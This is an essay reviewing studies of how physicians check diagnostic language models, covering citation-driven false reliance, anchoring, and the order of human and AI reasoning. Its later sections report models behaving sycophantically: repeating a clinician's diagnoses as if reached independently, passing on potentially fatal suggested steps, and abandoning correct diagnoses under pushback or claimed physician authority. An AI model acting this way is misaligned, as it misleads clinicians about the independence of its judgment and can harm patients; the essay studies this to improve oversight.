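Citations seem to offer a firmer basis for checking than the model's own argument, because the clinician can read a source the model didn't write. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* summarizes a randomized study in which physicians placed more trust in a urology system that cited sources than in ChatGPT. The review gives verifiability scores of 84 percent for the urology system and 35 percent for ChatGPT.

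*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what physicians do with citations. The system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, repeats the search if it rates the results insufficient, and uses Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, to write an answer from the passages it found.

The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered unaided, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources so that a well-known textbook wouldn't sway the physicians. They also told physicians to rate the support regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

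Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. To see how well they chose, Chanda and colleagues used two measures of appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Each measure counts only decisions in which the advice could change the result:

adoption rate = switches to CORA's right answer / cases where the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

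retention rate = right answers kept / cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Chanda and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A physician who always accepted the advice would score 100 percent on adoption and 0 on retention, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. A physician who always judged the advice correctly would score 100 percent on both. These physicians were clearly using judgment, but they went wrong in about a third of the cases on each measure.

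Physicians made more errors by not following CORA's correct advice than by following its wrong advice, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. They missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up 17 right answers to bad advice. They also changed six right answers that CORA had agreed with, for reasons that can't be determined from the counts. Had they always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Had they always chosen the better of their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right in 692, or 94.0 percent.

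### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The overall rates conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

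Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a passage supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

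The groups are small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 34.8 percent is wide, from 17.2 to 52.6 percent, though even its upper end is far below 92.0 percent. A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passage more generously because they had changed their minds. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations added to the effect of the answer or of thinking again.

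Some other evidence suggests that the mere presence of a citation affects trust. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. To test whether this also holds for physicians, they propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only share its topic or contradict it, and with no passage.

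The physicians' ratings were informative, but less so than their behavior implied. When only the physician or only CORA was initially right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions (84 percent) if a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67 percent) if none did. A lack of apparent support was a reason to look further, but by itself it was a poor reason to reject the answer. About one in six answers with apparent support were still wrong.

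In the embolism case, many doctors would probably mark a real guideline passage on the D-dimer rule as supportive, especially if the rule's condition was in the next sentence, outside the highlighted text.

### What kind of display makes checking possible

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that developers should not present a chain of thought as an explanation until they can show that it is faithful, useful and better at getting people to reject wrong outputs. That standard is sensible for anything a hospital counts as a safeguard, but it is too strict for deciding whether to show the steps at all, because helping clinicians accept correct advice is also a benefit. The paper cites the philosopher Alex John London, who compares AI with drugs that doctors prescribe because trials show they work, even though nobody fully understands their mechanism. On that view, a doctor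 deciding whether to trust a model needs its record on similar patients more than an explanation of its reasoning.

A clinician who wants to check an answer needs something to compare it with. In the X-ray study, this was the image. For the students in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, it may have been the arguments against an answer. A longer or better organized account of the model's own view doesn't necessarily help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people evaluate GPT-5's reasoning on non-medical problems, some of it with planted errors, in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning.

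Showing people that several parts of a system agree can make them follow its advice more, even when agreement doesn't make the advice more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people received AI advice on used-car prices based on photographs and specifications. The advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People who could see the separate assessments followed the advice more when the assessments matched, but conflicts did not change their behavior. A screen showing that the history, the laboratory result and the guideline all point away from embolism could similarly make a doctor more likely to accept that conclusion.

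*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers detected few omissions in a model's reasoning, and suggests that they may supply the missing premise themselves without noticing. A doctor who knows the D-dimer rule well could read "the D-dimer is normal" and assume that the model had already considered the patient's risk. Displaying the model's steps more clearly would not prevent this.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn when a search found little, state whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and require an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer. For the D-dimer step, the screen could show the whole recommendation, including the limit of 50 percent, beside the doctor's own estimate of the patient's risk, with an empty space if nobody had recorded one. The doctor would then have to compare the estimate with the limit, or supply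 the missing estimate, rather than remember that the rule has a condition.

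## Who reasons first, and the risk of anchoring

A screen that shows the doctor's own estimate beside the model's advice is useful only if the doctor has an estimate. Doctors have one if they work through the case before opening the model's answer, but if they start from that answer, they may never form their own and will then have little to compare it with.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first diagnosis one has seen or formed. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* defines premature closure as ending the diagnostic process before gathering or verifying all the information. Suppose the doctor in the embolism case begins by reading that a clot is excluded. It is anchoring if the doctor then estimates the patient's risk but sets it too low, and premature closure if the doctor never estimates it.

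The timing of misleading information seems to matter. In the randomized experiment *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, biasing information shortened the time students spent on a case only when it came early. The paper argues that premature closure results from confidence in an early hypothesis and that students who lack knowledge are more susceptible to it. If a model's answer has the same effect, the start of the case is the worst time to show it.

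But a doctor who diagnoses first can also anchor on that diagnosis. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who listed their own diagnoses before using AMIE, a diagnostic model from Google, tended to stay close to their original lists. The paper suggests that the two-stage design may have made this worse.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. The AI was GPT-4 with a long custom prompt. One group of 27 physicians saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis,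 and kept or revised their answers.

The system could also compare the two assessments in a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and summarized the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the system about any of this. The table was meant to appear automatically for physicians who answered first, but the AI left it out in 10 percent of their cases. It was optional for those who saw the AI's analysis first.

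| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, physician second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders led to better results than conventional resources. Results were 3.0 percentage points higher with AI first than with the clinician first, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

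The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points (1.1 to 16). These items make up only 4 of the 19 points for each case, so the gap is about a third of a point. This was also a secondary outcome in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory. Still, these answers most directly affect what happens to a patient, and the result goes against the advice that clinicians should think first.

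The 75 percent is the score for the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate group. Their rise to 82 percent therefore includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case again. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial's main gap for oversight is that it doesn't report separately how physicians responded when the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether physicians catch more of the AI's mistakes when they reason first or when the AI does.

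The order also affected how independent the AI's assessment was. The prompt instructed the AI to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but the AI didn't reliably do so. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48 percent of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses from a comparable physician in only 3 percent. Some of the agreement in the side-by-side table could therefore arise because the physician's answers had influenced the AI. Software could prevent this by saving the physician's answer and sending the AI only the case.

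### Whether a first opinion helps catch the model's errors

An older experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), did separate right advice from wrong. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 dog X-rays. An image classifier flagged the findings it predicted to be present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional answer.

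The radiologists who answered first were less influenced by the AI. They reported 65 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 71 percent for those who saw the flags immediately. Nearly all of this difference came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree about the right answer, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
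|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first thus gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and cost 2 points when it was right. If p is the share of findings on which the AI is wrong, answering first improves overall accuracy only when

4p > 2(1 − p)

So p must be above one third. The AI in the study was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. The study had too few radiologists for the exact threshold to be reliable, but the arithmetic shows why a procedure that helps people resist wrong advice can still lower their average score.

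Most of the disadvantage came from reluctance to change an answer. Radiologists who had answered first revised only 5 percent of the findings on which they disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful.

The opposite happened in a study of PULSE, an AI agent that combines a medical language model with searches of the research literature. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult endocrinology cases, many involving very rare diseases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. PULSE's leading diagnosis was right in 47 of the 82 cases.

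The table gives the range across physicians. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Diagnosed first, then revised | Had help from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Final leading diagnosis right | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–62.2% |
| Right when PULSE was wrong | 0–3 of 35 cases | 3–14 of 35 cases |
| Wrong when PULSE was right | 4–10 of 47 cases | 6–20 of 47 cases |
| Correction rate (wrong first diagnoses put right) | 35.4–47.2% | No first diagnosis recorded |
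| Misleading rate (right first diagnoses changed to wrong) | Roughly 28% on average (estimate) | No first diagnosis recorded |

Huang and colleagues chart the misleading rates without stating the figures, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Working alone, the five junior specialists were right in 34.6 percent of cases, or about 142 of their 410 combined diagnoses. If they corrected 41 percent of the other 268, the middle of the published range, they would have gained about 111 right answers. They ended with about 213, using the middle of the range for final accuracy, so they must have lost about 142 + 111 − 213 = 40 of their original right answers, or 28 percent. The true figure could be well above or below this, but it probably isn't low enough to fit the paper's statement that switches from right to wrong were rare.

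The second row of the table matters most for oversight. After reading PULSE's output, the specialists who had diagnosed first were right in at most three of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong. Recording their own diagnosis first did very little to protect them from its errors. Physicians who had the output from the start avoided more of those errors, but they also missed more of the diagnoses that PULSE got right.

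This doesn't prove that early access makes physicians more independent. The two arrangements involved different physicians, in small groups with different levels of experience. Physicians asked to revise an answer may also have read PULSE's output more closely than those who received it with the rest of the case.

Differences in the clinicians' accuracy may explain part of the conflict with the X-ray study. The veterinary radiologists were about 90 percent accurate, close to the AI's 94 percent, so they had good reason to trust their own reading. The junior endocrinologists were right about a third of the time alone, while PULSE was right 57 percent of the time. Deferring to PULSE was usually sensible for them, but they were poorly placed to recognize when they shouldn't. PULSE also presented a reasoned diagnosis, which may be more persuasive than a flag on an image.

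The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study of CORA also answered first, but they gave up some right answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's advice first, so it can't show whether answering first made this less common.

### An assistant that advises during the consultation

Some products give advice while the doctor is still talking to the patient, so neither side completes an assessment before the other begins. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 Spanish family physicians. Each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The cases were deliberately hard. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed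 possible diagnoses, brief reasons, and questions to ask. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it, a gain of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was correct in 57.0 percent with the assistant and 47.8 percent without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Physicians weren't allowed to look anything up in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice would probably be smaller.

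To look for over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background when physicians couldn't see it. They then counted how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion in consultations where that suggestion was wrong.

| | Matched the wrong suggestion | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion visible | 29 of 51 | 55.8% |
| Suggestion hidden | 19 of 47 | 38.8% |

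The hidden suggestions make this a much better test than counting how often doctors agreed with a wrong answer. Physicians who never saw the suggestion still made the same mistake in nearly two fifths of these consultations, so deference can't explain all of the 55.8 percent. The additional 17.0 percentage points are the sign of over-reliance, but their confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

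The assistant's only input was the conversation, so its information depended on what the physician asked. If the physician never asked about a swollen leg, the assistant might never receive that information. This could explain some of the shared errors, and it makes a real-time assistant less independent of the physician than one that receives a full written case.

The benefit also varied with difficulty. The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points (0.6 to 16.3) on the easiest quarter. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without the assistant often got wrong. Some cases would have landed in that group by chance, and accuracy on them would have looked better with the assistant even if it had no effect. The reverse applies to the easy cases. The pattern is plausible, but these figures probably exaggerate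 it.

### When it is worth committing first

The studies don't support a general rule that doctors make better diagnoses if they think first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI first did at least as well. In the PULSE study, those who diagnosed first followed the AI more closely. Only the X-ray experiment found the expected protection against wrong advice, and it was small. Better models strengthen the case for showing the advice early, at least on average, because a doctor who stays close to the advice will be wrong less often.

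The argument for having doctors commit to a diagnosis first is stronger when the aim is to check the model. A hospital cannot tell whether its doctors correct the model's errors or adopt them unless it knows what the doctors thought before they saw the model's answer. In the PULSE study, nobody could calculate a correction or misleading rate for the physicians who had the model's help from the start, because they had recorded no first diagnosis. A large enough set of first diagnoses would also show whether doctors and the model tend to make the same errors.

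A recorded first view might also help a doctor defend a later decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after an AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI, nearly 75 percent of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure fell to 53 percent when the radiologist read the scan both before and after the AI. The jurors may have credited the extra reading rather than the order.

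Asking clinicians to answer first seems to add only a little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, and the difference wasn't significant. Without the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in either order. Other arrangements can also add time, and the real-time assistant lengthened consultations by an average of 35 seconds.

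In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, participants typically described forming their own view before using a model to verify or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The results from CORA and PULSE suggest that it is hard to take ideas from a model without being persuaded by it.

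Resistance to correct advice is the more serious problem, and a doctor could limit it by first recording an estimate of risk instead of a complete diagnosis. A complete diagnosis gives the doctor a position to defend, whereas an estimate of risk is only one input to the decision. In the embolism case, the doctor could record that a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis before opening the model's answer. This would take a few seconds and supply the three points that the record lacked. None of these studies tested such a partial commitment.

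It is harder to decide whether the model should also be given that judgment. The model needs the doctor's suspicion to calculate the Wells score correctly, but the same note could push it toward the doctor's preferred diagnosis. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an untested idea, recording both preliminary judgments before either is shared with the other side. For embolism, the software could prompt the model for an assessment without the doctor's suspicion, save it, then add the suspicion and prompt again. The doctor could then see what the added information had changed.

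## What the model does when a clinician corrects or misleads it

Suppose the doctor in the embolism case tells the model that the patient's risk is high, so a normal D-dimer doesn't exclude a clot. The model should withdraw its conclusion and recommend a scan. If another doctor insists that a normal D-dimer always excludes a clot, the model should maintain that it doesn't. Doctors can correct the model's mistakes only if it accepts valid corrections, but if it accepts every correction, it will also adopt the doctors' mistakes.

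Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs whether or not they are true, also makes the model's agreement hard to interpret. A colleague who reaches the same diagnosis without having heard the doctor's provides some evidence that it is right, but the agreement of a model that has already read the doctor's diagnosis may be little more than repetition.

### How a clinician's view enters the model's answer

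Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration produced a differential diagnosis and a list of next steps for every case, 20 times under each of three conditions:

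- The model saw the case alone.
- It also saw an expert's differential diagnosis, which included the correct diagnosis, and the expert's next steps.
- It saw misleading input instead. The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and substituted next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

Whenever the model saw a clinician's input, the prompt told it to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

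Lopez and colleagues looked for content steering, in which a model repeats a clinician's diagnoses or plans as if it had reached them independently. A clinician can see open agreement and discount it, but a diagnosis repeated this way looks like any other on the model's list.

A model and an expert will share some diagnoses even when they work separately, so the researchers measured the change in overlap after the model read the expert's list. If an expert lists five diagnoses, and the model names two of them when working alone and four after reading the list, the overlap rises from 40 to 80 percent, and the 40-point increase measures steering.

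After the models saw the expert's input, the share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent, and the share that included at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. The average overlap in diagnoses rose by 10.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting and by 48.5 points for Qwen3-80B-Instruct. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers of real physicians from the trial by Everett and colleagues. The share of its answers that included at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent.

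### Better answers or borrowed ones

The clinician's input also changed how often the model's list contained the correct diagnosis:

| | Expert input | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, in percentage points | +20.4 | −5.4 |
| Range across configurations | +9.2 to +44.2 | +0.2 to −29.8 |
| Configurations with a significant change | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The first column doesn't prove that models reason better with an expert's help, because the expert's list contained the answer. A model that missed the correct diagnosis in 30 of 100 cases would gain 20 points if it copied the correct diagnosis from the expert's list in 20 of those cases, without judging any of the items. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this copying from better reasoning. All 21 configurations also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which is somewhat better evidence of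 reasoning, because copying a list doesn't by itself show which item is right. Comparing how often each model adopted the correct item and the wrong items from the same list would be a further check.

For a doctor who already has the right diagnosis on the list, an echo adds nothing except unearned confidence.

The average loss was only 5.4 points, but the misleading input was mild in that it left out the right diagnosis without arguing for a particular wrong one. Even so, some models dropped a diagnosis they would have listed on their own. GPT-4o lost the most, 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 on its higher reasoning settings. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's losses, though they were modest on every setting.

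### When the model repeats a harmful plan

The misleading next steps allowed the researchers to test whether a model passes on a dangerous suggestion. Clinicians rated the potential harm of each step on a World Health Organization scale, which left 246 steps with at least mild potential for harm. The table shows the average share that the models repeated:

| Potential harm | In at least one of 20 answers | In more than half of 20 answers | Relative reduction |
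|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76.3% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 83.5% |

Most configurations repeated the more dangerous steps less often, but GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of the potentially fatal ones at least once, compared with 11.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting. The published percentages imply that this "death" group had only 27 steps, so each step changes a model's percentage by almost four points.

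The last two columns show the effect of a majority filter. The software puts the same case to the model 20 times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. If the answers are independent, the filter works like this:

| Chance that a step appears in one answer | Chance that it appears at least once in 20 | Chance that it passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | Almost 0% |
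| 30% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

The filter therefore removes suggestions the model repeats occasionally and keeps those it repeats nearly every time. For 10 of the 21 configurations, it removed every potentially fatal step. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6 percent of these steps, and Llama-3.3-70B repeated 33.3 percent.

The reductions probably overstate what a hospital would gain. They compare the filter with a reader who sees all 20 answers, whereas a doctor normally sees one. A step with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each answer would reach the reader of all 20 about 64 percent of the time, but the doctor only 5 percent of the time. The "at least one" figures also include steps that a model might have suggested without prompting. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average overlap with the harmful steps was at most about half a point higher than when the model worked alone.

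The filter also discarded 20.5 percent of the expert's helpful steps and kept 73.1 percent. The expert had already proposed these steps, so the test doesn't show how often the filter would delete a good idea that the clinician hadn't thought of. Such ideas are much of the reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

A simpler safeguard is to change the prompt. Lopez and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on its low setting. They put a statement of low confidence before the clinician's input, told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, or did both.

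All three versions recovered the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini had lost after misleading input. Claude included the correct diagnosis in 70.5 percent of answers when it worked alone, 67.3 percent after ordinary misleading input, and 73.0 percent with the statement of low confidence. All three models still benefited from expert input.

The prompts also reduced the share of harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of their answers. This share fell from 24.2 to 1.2 percent for steps with moderate potential for harm, but only from 3.7 to 2.9 percent for the most dangerous steps. One version of the prompt made GPT-5 more likely to repeat a potentially fatal step at least once.

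A doctor who is confidently wrong won't say that their reasoning may be poor. But the software could add the warning to every case without asking the doctor, because it didn't reduce the benefit of expert input. That would be a sensible default for initial input, though the researchers didn't test whether the warning helps once the doctor starts arguing with the model.

### Disputes over several turns

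To study such arguments, Lopez and colleagues took the answers in which a model's list of diagnoses included the correct one, and asked the model to choose a final diagnosis from that list. A scripted clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. They define a model's corrigibility as the share of its wrong choices that it corrected, and its susceptibility as the share of its correct choices that it abandoned.

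The last column of the table adds a calculation of the chance that the doctor is right after the model switches to the doctor's diagnosis. This chance is c / (c + s), where c is corrigibility and s is susceptibility. The formula assumes that either the doctor or the model is right and that each is equally likely to be.

| Model | Wrong choices put right | Right choices abandoned | Chance the doctor is right after a switch |
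|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B accept practically any argument. They will correct their answer when a doctor points out a false step, but they would accept a false correction just as readily. If a doctor's correction has a 50 percent chance of being right, the model's agreement raises that chance to only 50 or 51 percent. The useful opinion from such a model is therefore the one it gives before it hears the doctor's.

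GPT-5 with high reasoning is hard to persuade, so its agreement is stronger evidence that the doctor is right. However, it rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. On the same assumptions, the doctor still has a 44 percent chance of being right when the model doesn't change its answer. A doctor who has found a real error in one step of the model's reasoning shouldn't assume they are wrong because the model disagrees, and may do better to overrule it than to keep arguing. Lopez and colleagues recommend treating such a model as a separate second opinion.

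Neither type of model is ideal, and adding reasoning to GPT-5 replaced one problem with another. A model that tends to keep its answer when a doctor disagrees is safer only if that answer is usually right.

Models responded to the quality of the argument, but not uniformly. In 20 of 21 configurations, a plausible wrong diagnosis was more persuasive than a poor one. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7 percent of cases when the wrong one came with supporting reasons, compared with 16.5 percent when it was only asserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis less often with reasons (42.9 percent) than without them (73.9 percent). A doctor therefore can't assume that a model that abandons a diagnosis has weighed the reasons against it.

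The arguments were short and polished, and the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list. Correcting a model that has not considered the right disease could be harder. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the models more likely to keep correct answers than they would be with new patients.

### Disagreement without new evidence

Newer models still change their diagnoses under pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient repeated a false belief over three turns. The patient never added a symptom or a test result, so nothing in the conversation justified a new diagnosis. On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2 percent of conversations.

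A patient who expressed mild doubt and named no disease had a larger effect on the leading diagnosis, changing it in 65.0 percent of conversations on average. A doctor who tests a model by asking whether it is sure may therefore get a new answer even if the old one was right.

Of the two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a false but closely related diagnosis in 10.7 percent of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7 percent. Sonnet changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5 percent and Luna in 41.5 percent, often to one the patient hadn't suggested. Some of Luna's changes may reflect general instability, because it also changed its answer fairly often after a neutral question. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for a product that uses it.

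A model may also be more likely to accept a false correction when the user claims to be a physician. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), users challenged five open-weight models' correct answers to 500 consumer health questions. The odds that a model accepted the false claim were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The acceptance rates were 9.0 percent for claimed physicians and 5.1 percent for laypeople. Both are much lower than in the diagnostic disputes, probably because a false claim about an established fact is easier to reject than a plausible alternative diagnosis.

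Models gave way less often when the user cited invented sources to support the challenge. They did so 5.7 percent of the time with several sources and 8.7 percent with none. After giving an answer, the models spent more of their written reasoning evaluating the user's evidence than when the same evidence came with the original question, which suggests an explanation. They gave way in about 77 percent of cases when more than 40 percent of the reasoning was about their own earlier answer. Ping and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may not show what caused the change.

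One possible remedy is to make the diagnosis separately from the conversation. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who emphasized facts that fitted a wrong self-diagnosis. Six older models lost 7 to 39 points of accuracy, and prompts warning about bias helped little. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis instead, accuracy recovered by roughly 10 to 39 points for most models. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the separation, because o1-mini may have been better at diagnosis than the models it replaced. A fairer test would have the same model read the finished conversation in a fresh session and make the diagnosis.

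### Whether correcting one step changes the later ones

When a doctor corrects one step, the model needs to rework everything that depended on it. In the embolism case, changing "low risk" to "high risk" is useless if the next line still rules out a clot based on the D-dimer. Xu and colleagues found in their audit that many edits leave the answer unchanged.

The closest medical test used images. In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the features of a skin lesion and then decide whether the lesion was a melanoma. They took 73 cases in which the model had misdiagnosed the lesion and misidentified at least one feature. In the model's written reasoning, they replaced the false features with the correct ones, an average of 2.26 per case, and had the model diagnose the lesion again.

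Correcting the steps fixed 20 of the 73 wrong diagnoses, about 27 percent, and raised accuracy over the whole test set of 395 images from 80.8 to 85.8 percent. In the other 53 cases, the model had the correct features and still gave the wrong answer. The researchers knew which diagnoses were wrong before they intervened, but a doctor wouldn't, and might edit reasoning that had led to a correct diagnosis.

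*ASCENT* (2026) tested o3-mini on written cases that unfold in stages, giving it either the correct diagnostic impression from the previous stage or its own. At the third step, the model's score for the next impression was 0.82 with the correct impression and 0.03 with its own, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it relied on its own impressions, the model went wrong in 275 of 305 cases and never recovered. Correct earlier steps clearly helped, although part of the gain may have come from the correct impression revealing much of the next one.

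Outside medicine, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials on school mathematics and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Errors in early steps led to wrong answers more often than errors in late ones. If the same holds for corrections, a doctor's edit will have the most influence in difficult cases, where it is also most likely to be mistaken.

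An error may begin before the step where it becomes visible. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives an example about a boy with type 1 diabetes. The reasoning goes wrong at step 2, steps 3 and 4 look plausible, and step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. A doctor who corrected only step 5 would leave the error at step 2 in place.

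How the doctor makes the correction also matters. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pointing out an error in conversation with editing the model's reasoning directly, using science and mathematics problems. After an edit, the software also removed the text that followed and rewrote what remained as a new prompt. Editing fixed the targeted step in 78.9 percent of attempts with GPT-4o, compared with 67.4 percent for conversation. With Claude 3.7, the figures were 83.5 and 70.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit just as closely and justify it.

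Software can also correct a faulty step before it affects the rest of the reasoning. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, wrote rules that edited a model's reasoning as the model generated it, so that it continued from the corrected text. On constructed cases of sudden hearing loss caused by damage to the inner ear or nerve, the share of answers that followed the clinical protocol rose from 25.1 to 83.5 percent. This is strong evidence that edits can redirect later reasoning when experts know in advance which mistake to look for. The evidence is weaker for a doctor who finds an unexpected error in a single case.

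None of these experiments asked practicing clinicians to correct one step of a current commercial model's diagnostic reasoning and then checked every later step. Such a test would need to include both true and false corrections and record whether the model's conclusion changed to the one the correction implied, because any other change could simply result from the model's answers being unstable.

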